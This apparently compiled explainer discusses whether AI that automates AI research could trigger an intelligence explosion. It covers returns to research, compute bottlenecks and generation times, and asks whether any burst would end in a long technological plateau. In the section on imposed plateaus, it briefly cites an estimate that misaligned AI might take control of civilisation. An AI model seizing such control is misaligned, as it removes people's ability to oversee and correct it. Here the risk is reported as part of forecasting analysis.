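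In recursive self-improvement, as this process is now called, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that such feedback is not new, since better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for growth that needs no human help. Whether this would prevent a plateau depends on whether progress would keep speeding up without more computers or people. Good assumed it would, but each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress slows down.

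### When does the loop speed up?

Jones's equation, which explained why economic growth may need ever more researchers, can describe both possibilities. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's paper of August 2026, sets out how economists adapt the equation:

1. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people. With computing power *C*, the workforce *L* is *C* × *A*, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.
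2. Putting *CA* in place of *L* turns dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β) into dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, δC^λA^(λ−β).
4. If *C* is fixed, growth speeds up when *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down when it is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through an example of each in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Later doublings take more, because ideas get harder to find.

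| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing case: papers needed | Slowing case: months | Explosive case: papers needed | Explosive case: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If *λ* is 1, *β* is about 1.6 in the slowing case and 0.6 in the explosive one, so ideas get harder to find in both. In the slowing case, the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress tapers off. In the explosive case, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency would reach infinity after eight months if nothing intervened.

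### How strong are the returns?

The ratio *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The loop speeds up if the ratio is above one. Researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the work. In Jones's model, steady growth equals *λn*/*β*, where *n* is the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by *n* gives *λ*/*β*.

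Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It is the yearly efficiency gain of the typical algorithm for large problems (28%) divided by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%).

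Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They raised them to a best guess of 1 to 4, because efficiency data leave out new abilities and many improvements made after training. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a period of fixed hardware, because past researchers had always had growing computing power. This range allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

Even a fizzle could begin with very fast progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in about 300 days. The slowdown would become obvious only later, since the tenth doubling would take more than 14 months.

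Later work has not narrowed the range much. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the returns at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their estimate with others. One estimate for language models is higher, at 1.9.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model beyond software. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. A simple simulation reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. So a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself through software alone might sustain itself with help from the rest of the economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, cautions that the basic model assumes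 tasks only people can do never slow down the rest, though fast enough automation could make up for such bottlenecks. It adds that explosive growth may take decades to appear if the feedback is only just strong enough.

### Would AI researchers run short of computers?

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

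Extra researchers might compensate for scarce computers by planning better experiments, or they might just wait longer for the same machines. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is closer to the truth. In their main model, researchers and computing power can easily substitute for each other. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can hardly substitute for each other at all, so adding researchers alone would achieve little. The available data don't yet show which model is right.

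Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can also be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research might also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

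These workarounds help less if the best methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In their extreme model of what this could mean, capability equals training compute multiplied by software quality, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further adds nothing until someone builds more computers, so AI research alone could not end that plateau. A more hopeful explanation of the evidence is that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. They might find different methods if that growth stopped.

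### Would the returns last?

Returns above one can't last forever, because software eventually approaches the best that its hardware allows. Eth and Davidson accept this but see no reason why that limit should be just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. Developers will probably train that AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently.

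The loop could also stall much earlier because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it a hundred times as fast cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt because progress speeds up at first and then stops. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

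People may remain the bottleneck in AI research for some time. AI may soon write all the code, but other tasks could take it longer to learn. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more repetition and waste as the number of AI agents grows, which would mean a low *λ* in Jones's equation.

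The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for scepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people requires growth to keep accelerating through a long series of improvements. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it:

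- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One slow step can hold up all the others.
- Physical resources are limited.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also finds the best-known philosophical defences inadequate. David Chalmers, for example, relied on the premise that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which is what sceptics doubt.

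Thorstad's criticism works well against Good, who gave no estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. It is weaker against the newer models, which already include diminishing returns as *β*. Sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold increase in chip researchers, which an AI workforce could match with just over four doublings of software efficiency. Whether gains count as linear also depends on the scale used to measure them, as the chess ratings showed. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume an explosion, but we would have to measure the returns to know whether they are below one.

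### More researchers or better ones?

The equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that this absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For the same reason, Ord says the equation describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

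That lower bound assumes that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress:

- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. If only this improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only this improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

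AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability at 3.45, using METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. In that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so if half of all research needs people now, two doublings would leave 8%.

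Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

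The capability estimate may be too high, because METR's tests are tidier than real research. Naam estimated that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks averaged roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was close to that average. If those tasks are the better guide, people could remain a bottleneck for longer than Tadepalli's central estimate implies.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

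Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop at AI companies as follows:

1. Software efficiency and research inputs, including computers for experiments, have each grown about threefold a year, so the returns to research are about one.
2. With returns of one, the loop sustains itself if doubling software efficiency also doubles research output.
3. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research output by roughly 15%.
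4. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point.

AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think each point is worth more than it used to be, so an average over the whole period understates the loop's current strength. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

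The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He compared AI's present contribution to its own improvement with what it would take to overcome diminishing returns. Part of the evidence is OpenAI's finding that its models succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Fully automated research would require AI to link many tasks into projects lasting weeks or months. A chart from Anthropic likewise shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none alone.

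Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that if the loop were as weak as Naam suggests, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. That is plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody has measured well.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sums up the debate that followed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. On the other side, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Naam's claim that there was no sign of faster progress is now out of date. But a faster pace does not prove that the loop can sustain itself, since progress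 could settle at the new rate.

Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. That progress is a good reason not to read too much into AI's present failures. Patel also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. But mathematics is a weaker guide to the speed of AI research, because a computer can often check a proof quickly, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

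### Why the length of each round matters

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design a model, train it and deploy it before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Two hypothetical loops both start with a capability of 1. In the first, each round takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. In the second, each round adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before.

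| Rounds completed | Fixed generation time: year | Fixed generation time: capability | Shrinking generation time: year | Shrinking generation time: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 million | 1.94 | 6 |

The loop with the fixed generation time grows far faster in each round, but it never reaches infinity because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. The other loop fits infinitely many rounds into two years, so its capability passes every finite level by then. In the usual continuous equation, the rule of adding the square reaches infinity after one year, but only because the equation ignores the time each round takes.

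Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times that shrink towards zero are not enough. If they are 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite. About 12,400 generations fit into the first ten years, but growth does not reach infinity in any finite time.

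Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably soon run out. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. They argue that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They may well be right about a large acceleration, but any minimum time per round still rules out growth to infinity.

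### From human speed to a final plateau

Ord expects a self-improving AI to go through four phases if each round raises capability by about the same percentage:

1. People do nearly all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
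4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Suppose each round of AI research doubles capability. The first round with AI's help takes eight months, and each later round takes three-quarters as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Capability rises 256-fold in the first 29 months and then doubles every month. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, capability would get close to it about a year later. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the plateau by only ten months.

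If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would settle into a straight line once the generation time stopped shrinking.

The height of the plateau depends on which limit stops the rise. Ord lists several candidates:

- **Intelligence itself:** even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts and could not predict everything.
- **Resources:** greater intelligence might need more matter and energy than the solar system can supply.
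- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Methods:** the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible software.
- **Data:** some knowledge is missing from any available training data, often because people can't put it into words.
- **The starting system:** the first self-improving AI may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of the other limits.

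An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the greatest possible intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. Limits in hardware, methods or data might cause only temporary plateaus, because a new kind of chip or a new source of data could restart progress.

### Can measurements settle the outcome?

Companies could measure their returns to research and their generation times, and Ord suggests requiring them to report the latter. But a few years of data can't show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future path, and a weak period can come before or after a strong one.

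Two loops can also look almost the same for a long time and end very differently. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, growth never reaches infinity. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, growth can reach infinity after about 101 years. The hundredth round is only 4.5% shorter in the second loop, a difference far smaller than the error in any measure of AI progress.

Measurements are still useful for the shorter term. Returns well above one, along with rounds that keep getting shorter, would be evidence that progress will keep accelerating for a while. At present, Tadepalli's 95% range for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so AI could be on either side of the threshold.

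### What do experts expect?

Most experts take the possibility seriously but disagree about how likely it is to happen soon. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The survey asked whether this could happen, and saying yes is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will.

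Other forecasts give probabilities, but for different events. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave it 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if it could, an explosion might not follow, because full automation does not guarantee returns above one.

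In a debate of 27 November 2026, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. METR's researchers see plausible ways an acceleration could fade, but can't rule out a long and rapid one.

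The models differ mainly in how fast progress would be. If returns to research are strong, software could approach its limits within months of full automation. If they are weak, each doubling would take longer than the last. In all of the models, some limit would eventually end the rise. Automated researchers could overcome a plateau caused by a shortage of human researchers, but they would reach the limits of hardware, data and physics sooner than people would.

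## Could a long plateau follow an AI-driven burst of technology?

In some simple models of self-improving AI, progress goes to infinity, but in reality it would run into some limit. A few decades of very rapid change might therefore give way to a very long period with hardly any. The argument has three premises:

1. The laws of physics allow only so much technology, and only so much matter and energy is within reach.
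2. The faster a civilisation advances, the sooner it uses up the progress that remains.
3. AI could make technology advance much faster than it has so far.

If all three are true, a burst would bring the plateau sooner. Progress could also stop far below any physical limit, as it did after inventive periods in Rome and Song China.

### How long could growth continue?

Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

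Faster growth would get there much sooner. The table includes growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Open Philanthropy uses for "explosive growth".

| Growth | Time to grow 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold | Extra time if the limit is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,200 years | 116 years |
| 30% a year | 620 years | 9 years |
| Doubling every year | 230 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubling every month | 20 years | 3.3 months |

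These times are generous because they ignore how long it takes to reach the atoms. In 20 years, spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could reach only the nearest hundred or so stars. A civilisation that expanded at that speed in all directions would control a volume that grows with the cube of time. After *t* years, that volume grows by a fraction 3/*t* a year, which is 2% after 150 years but only 0.03% after 10,000. Exponential growth can't continue on resources that expand so slowly.

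Growth in energy use would also run into physical limits. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. At that rate, people would need the sun's entire output within about 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Nuclear fusion on Earth wouldn't help, because the reactors would eventually have to produce more power than the sun.

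*This Can Go On, Pt. 1* accepts that 2% growth can't last 8,200 years but argues that slower growth could continue for billions of years. This is true, but only if the growth is extremely slow. If the total growth from 8,200 years at 2% were spread over a billion years, the economy would double about once every 4 million years, which is slower than even the early Stone Age population grew. Anyone living in such an economy would call it a plateau, although it would still be growing.

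### Could ideas keep improving without more matter?

Progress often means using the same materials in better ways, so a limit on atoms isn't obviously a limit on technology. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, doesn't see why people couldn't keep adding value to each atom. There are also far more possible combinations than anyone could ever test. For example, 230 ingredients, each either included or left out, allow about 10⁶⁹ recipes.

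But an endless supply of untested ideas doesn't guarantee endless improvement. Chess has more possible games than the galaxy has atoms, yet nobody can play better than perfectly. Similarly, no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into work, however many designs engineers try.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* considers whether human experience could become valuable enough to sustain 2% annual growth. Suppose one second of bliss were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who enjoyed a year of such seconds, the economy would reach that total value in 9,150 years. For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better. Karnofsky grants that this isn't strictly impossible but sees no good reason to expect it.

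The first premise therefore seems very likely to be true of practical technology, but it is less clearly true of knowledge in general, since mathematicians will never run out of theorems to prove. The premise also assumes that physicists are roughly right about what is possible. Vinding mentions speculative ways around the limits, such as faster-than-light travel or energy from other universes, but considers them unlikely. Errors in our physics could also mean the true limits are lower than we think.

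### How far are computers from their limits?

Some machines are already close to a physical limit, but computers are much further from theirs. Large electric motors convert more than 90% of the energy they use into motion, so no future motor can be twice as efficient.

The best-known limit on their efficiency is Landauer's limit, which applies whenever a computer erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least

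k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is a physical constant (Boltzmann's constant) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple calculation erases about ten bits. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, 3 million times what chips achieve now. Colder computers could do more, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might not be subject to the limit at all.

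Forethought also estimated how much further software could improve and the energy supply could grow. The last column of the table assumes that each input keeps growing at about its recent pace.

| Source of improvement | Room left | Recent pace | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹²-fold | Threefold a year | 25 years |
| More efficient chips | 3 million-fold | 1.4-fold a year | 45 years |
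| More energy for AI, from sunlight on Earth | 300,000-fold | 1.8-fold a year | 21 years |
| More energy for AI, from the whole sun | A further billion-fold | 1.8-fold a year | A further 35 years |

At these rates, the improvements available on Earth would run out by about 2070, even without an intelligence explosion. But AI companies would run short of money much sooner, so the later stages would take longer unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

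The estimate for software is the least certain. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ calculations, 100,000 times as many as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. It multiplied this potential gain by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because AI could learn from better data than people do and use better methods than the brain. If developers could already match that GPT-6 with only 10²⁶ calculations, for example, they would have made a thousandfold gain, and the remaining room for improvement would shrink from about 10¹²-fold to about 10⁹-fold.

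Vinding cites a much higher limit from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. Computers would reach that limit in about 250 years if they kept doubling in power every two years. But a computer at that limit would have to turn all its mass into energy, so practical computers will presumably level off far below it.

### Technological maturity

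The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the technology that is physically possible and worth having. This would be the highest possible plateau, because engineers would have almost nothing left to improve. The inhabitants could still be immensely rich, and their economy could keep growing for a while as they settled more of the galaxy with existing technology. They could also go on making art and proving theorems.

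Such a plateau could last as long as the civilisation did, which Vinding suggests may be more than a trillion years. Plateaus in single technologies usually ended when a better design replaced the old one, but at technological maturity no better design would exist.

An AI-driven burst wouldn't necessarily lead to technological maturity. Ord points out that self-improving AI could level off well below the greatest possible intelligence. Even a very intelligent AI would need to build and test things.

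### Is the fastest growth already behind us?

Vinding questions the third premise. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3% in recent years, although it had doubled three times in between. Vinding argues that three doublings had always been enough to raise the growth rate until then. Computing power and the number of scientific papers also seem to have grown fastest some time between 1990 and 2010. If growth never exceeds these peaks, it will slow gradually over centuries as technology approaches its limits, without a burst.

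Slower population growth explains about one of the three percentage points by which world economic growth has fallen, and it would matter less if AI could do the work of additional people. The historical comparison also depends on early figures too rough to show reliably what happened over every three doublings. Vinding claims only that there is a real possibility that growth has already peaked, and accepts that a faster mode of growth, like the one Hanson predicts, may still come. A few years of world economic growth above 6% would be strong evidence that the peak hadn't passed.

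Even if Vinding is right, a peak in the growth rate isn't a plateau.

### Slow experiments and construction

An AI-driven burst could also end at a much lower plateau because some work can't go much faster. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* separates two claims that people often combine. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could then build science-fiction technology within a couple of years, which would be true only if a shortage of skilled workers were the main limit on technological progress.

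In many fields, progress depends on more than how fast researchers can think. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, the trial takes five years. Building a chip factory means waiting for concrete to set, machines to arrive and engineers to find out why the first chips don't work. Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many software developers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

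AI could shorten some of these delays. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI could pick only the ones that work, the same number of trials would produce about ten times as many drugs. *The Industrial Explosion* describes how physical work might speed up in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers and help the average worker perform as well as the best. Once those gains reached their limit, companies would have a strong reason to build robots, which could help build more robots.

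### How weak links hold back growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how a few slow tasks can limit a whole economy. A simple version of their model has two tasks:

Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is output.
- *x₁* is how much of the first task machines do, such as designing drugs.
- *x₂* is how much of the second task people do, such as running trials.
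- *ρ* sets how well more of one task can make up for too little of the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). The lower it is, the more the slow task matters.

Suppose that people keep doing one unit of the second task while machines do more and more of the first:

| Amount of the machine task | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.2 |
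|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.19 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a millionfold increase in one task only doubles output. Jones gives a real example in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People now have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive.

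The full model has many tasks. When machines take over one, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, so the ceiling on output rises as automation spreads. The table shows this ceiling relative to the output of an economy without machines, assuming machines can do unlimited amounts of every automated task.

| Share of tasks automated | Highest output, elasticity 0.5 | Highest output, elasticity 0.2 |
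|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 316 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Weak links cause a plateau in this model only if automation stops. If machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year, output keeps growing at that percentage divided by (1 − elasticity). Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites Jones's recent work for an automation rate of about 2% a year and an elasticity of 0.2. Growth would then be about 2.5% a year, close to the usual rate in rich countries.

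In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that automation speeds up growth in their model, but remarkably slowly, though they call their numbers very preliminary. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to matter less because AI will be more general than earlier machines. An AI that can control robots might learn hundreds of jobs at once, whereas a loom can only weave. If automation sped up to 20% of the remaining tasks a year, the formula would give growth of 25%.

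Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any essential tasks will resist automation for long. People may always want human judges, priests and athletes, which could hold down measured output. But that wouldn't stop technology from improving, because research doesn't depend on those jobs. A technological plateau would require weak links in research itself, most likely experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

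### Plateaus that people impose

Technology could also stop advancing without any technical obstacle, for example if a world government banned new technology. Past rulers could block inventions only within their own territory, and their successors often reversed their policies. AI could weaken both limits by watching for forbidden research everywhere and by continuing to enforce the government's original rules after its founders die.

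Schliesser quotes a paper that William MacAskill relies on, which argues that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue its aims for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Schliesser objects that this assumes world peace, since the great powers would first have to agree to create the institution. But a single country with an overwhelming lead in AI might not need anyone's agreement. Even then, a regime that locks in its values doesn't have to freeze technology. A lasting ban on progress is much less likely than lasting rule, because the rulers would have good reasons to keep improving medicine and weapons.

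A second possibility is collapse. In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives about a 1% chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to pre-industrial technology. He puts the chance of recovering from it at 95% or more, or below 90% if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Together, these figures imply a chance of about one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 that a collapse this century becomes permanent. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes control of civilisation at around 3%, but such an AI might continue to develop technology.

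People might also choose to stop. MacAskill and Ord have suggested a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. *What is the "long reflection"?* collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. Such a pause would postpone space settlement more than it would halt research. It would be hard to sustain that long because any group that began settling space early could claim the resources everyone else was leaving alone.

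Refusing to build advanced AI could have a similar effect by accident. *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* claims that a future without advanced AI would bring perpetual stagnation. Jones's model of a shrinking population lends this some support, but "perpetual" is too strong because birth rates could recover.

### How long does MacAskill expect stagnation to last?

MacAskill gave these probabilities for the rest of this century, with the warning that other views would be very reasonable:

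| Path of the world economy until 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slower growth, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Faster growth, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth of 2–4% a year, as in the past century | 25% |
| A catastrophe that kills billions | 10% |

He expects slower growth because research keeps getting harder and the population will probably shrink. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he compares a future world to present-day Switzerland, which has excellent scientists but could not drive much of the world's progress alone. Schliesser replies that most people still lack a Swiss education, so many potential researchers remain. Educating them could delay stagnation considerably, but only until everyone had such an education.

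Stagnation ends once one society starts innovating again, so MacAskill thinks it might well be over within a couple of centuries. But it could last much longer if the whole world shared a culture that discouraged innovation. He illustrates this with a 90% chance that stagnation lasts 200 years and a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000, which gives an average of 1,180 years. The 10% chance contributes 1,000 of those years, and there is no historical evidence for it.

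The length of a plateau matters to MacAskill partly because a stagnant world would remain exposed to dangers such as engineered pandemics without developing better defences. A 0.1% annual chance of a fatal catastrophe would add up to 18% over 200 years and 63% over 1,000. In a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, Piper points out a tension in the book's argument. If growth will hit hard limits anyway, a thousand-year delay hardly affects where civilisation ends up, yet Piper thinks few things could matter more than causing such a delay.

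The stagnation MacAskill describes is mostly an alternative to an AI-driven burst, not its aftermath, because it would result from a shortage of researchers that AI could end. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed how AI could compress a century of progress into a decade.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The plateaus that could follow a burst would differ greatly in height and length. The dates and durations below are rough judgements.

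| | Technological maturity | Bottlenecks | Ban, choice or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Near the physical limits | Very high in software, much lower in medicine, energy and construction | The level already reached, or lower after a collapse |
| Date | Decades to centuries after AI and robots can do nearly all work | Perhaps within a decade or two of automated AI research | Any time |
| Duration | As long as the civilisation lasts | Years to centuries, until someone speeds up the slow tasks | As long as every major power complies, or until people rebuild |
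| Early sign | World output grows by far more than 6% a year, and robots build most new factories | AI keeps improving, but drug approvals, building times and productivity hardly change | Worldwide limits on large AI models spread to ordinary research |

In late 2026, AI is proving famous conjectures while output per hour in the United States grows by about 2% a year, close to its long-run average. This looks most like the early sign of bottlenecks, but the early years of electric motors and computers looked much the same, because companies took decades to reorganise around them. If growth were still no faster ten years after AI could do most office work, slow adoption would be a much less convincing explanation.
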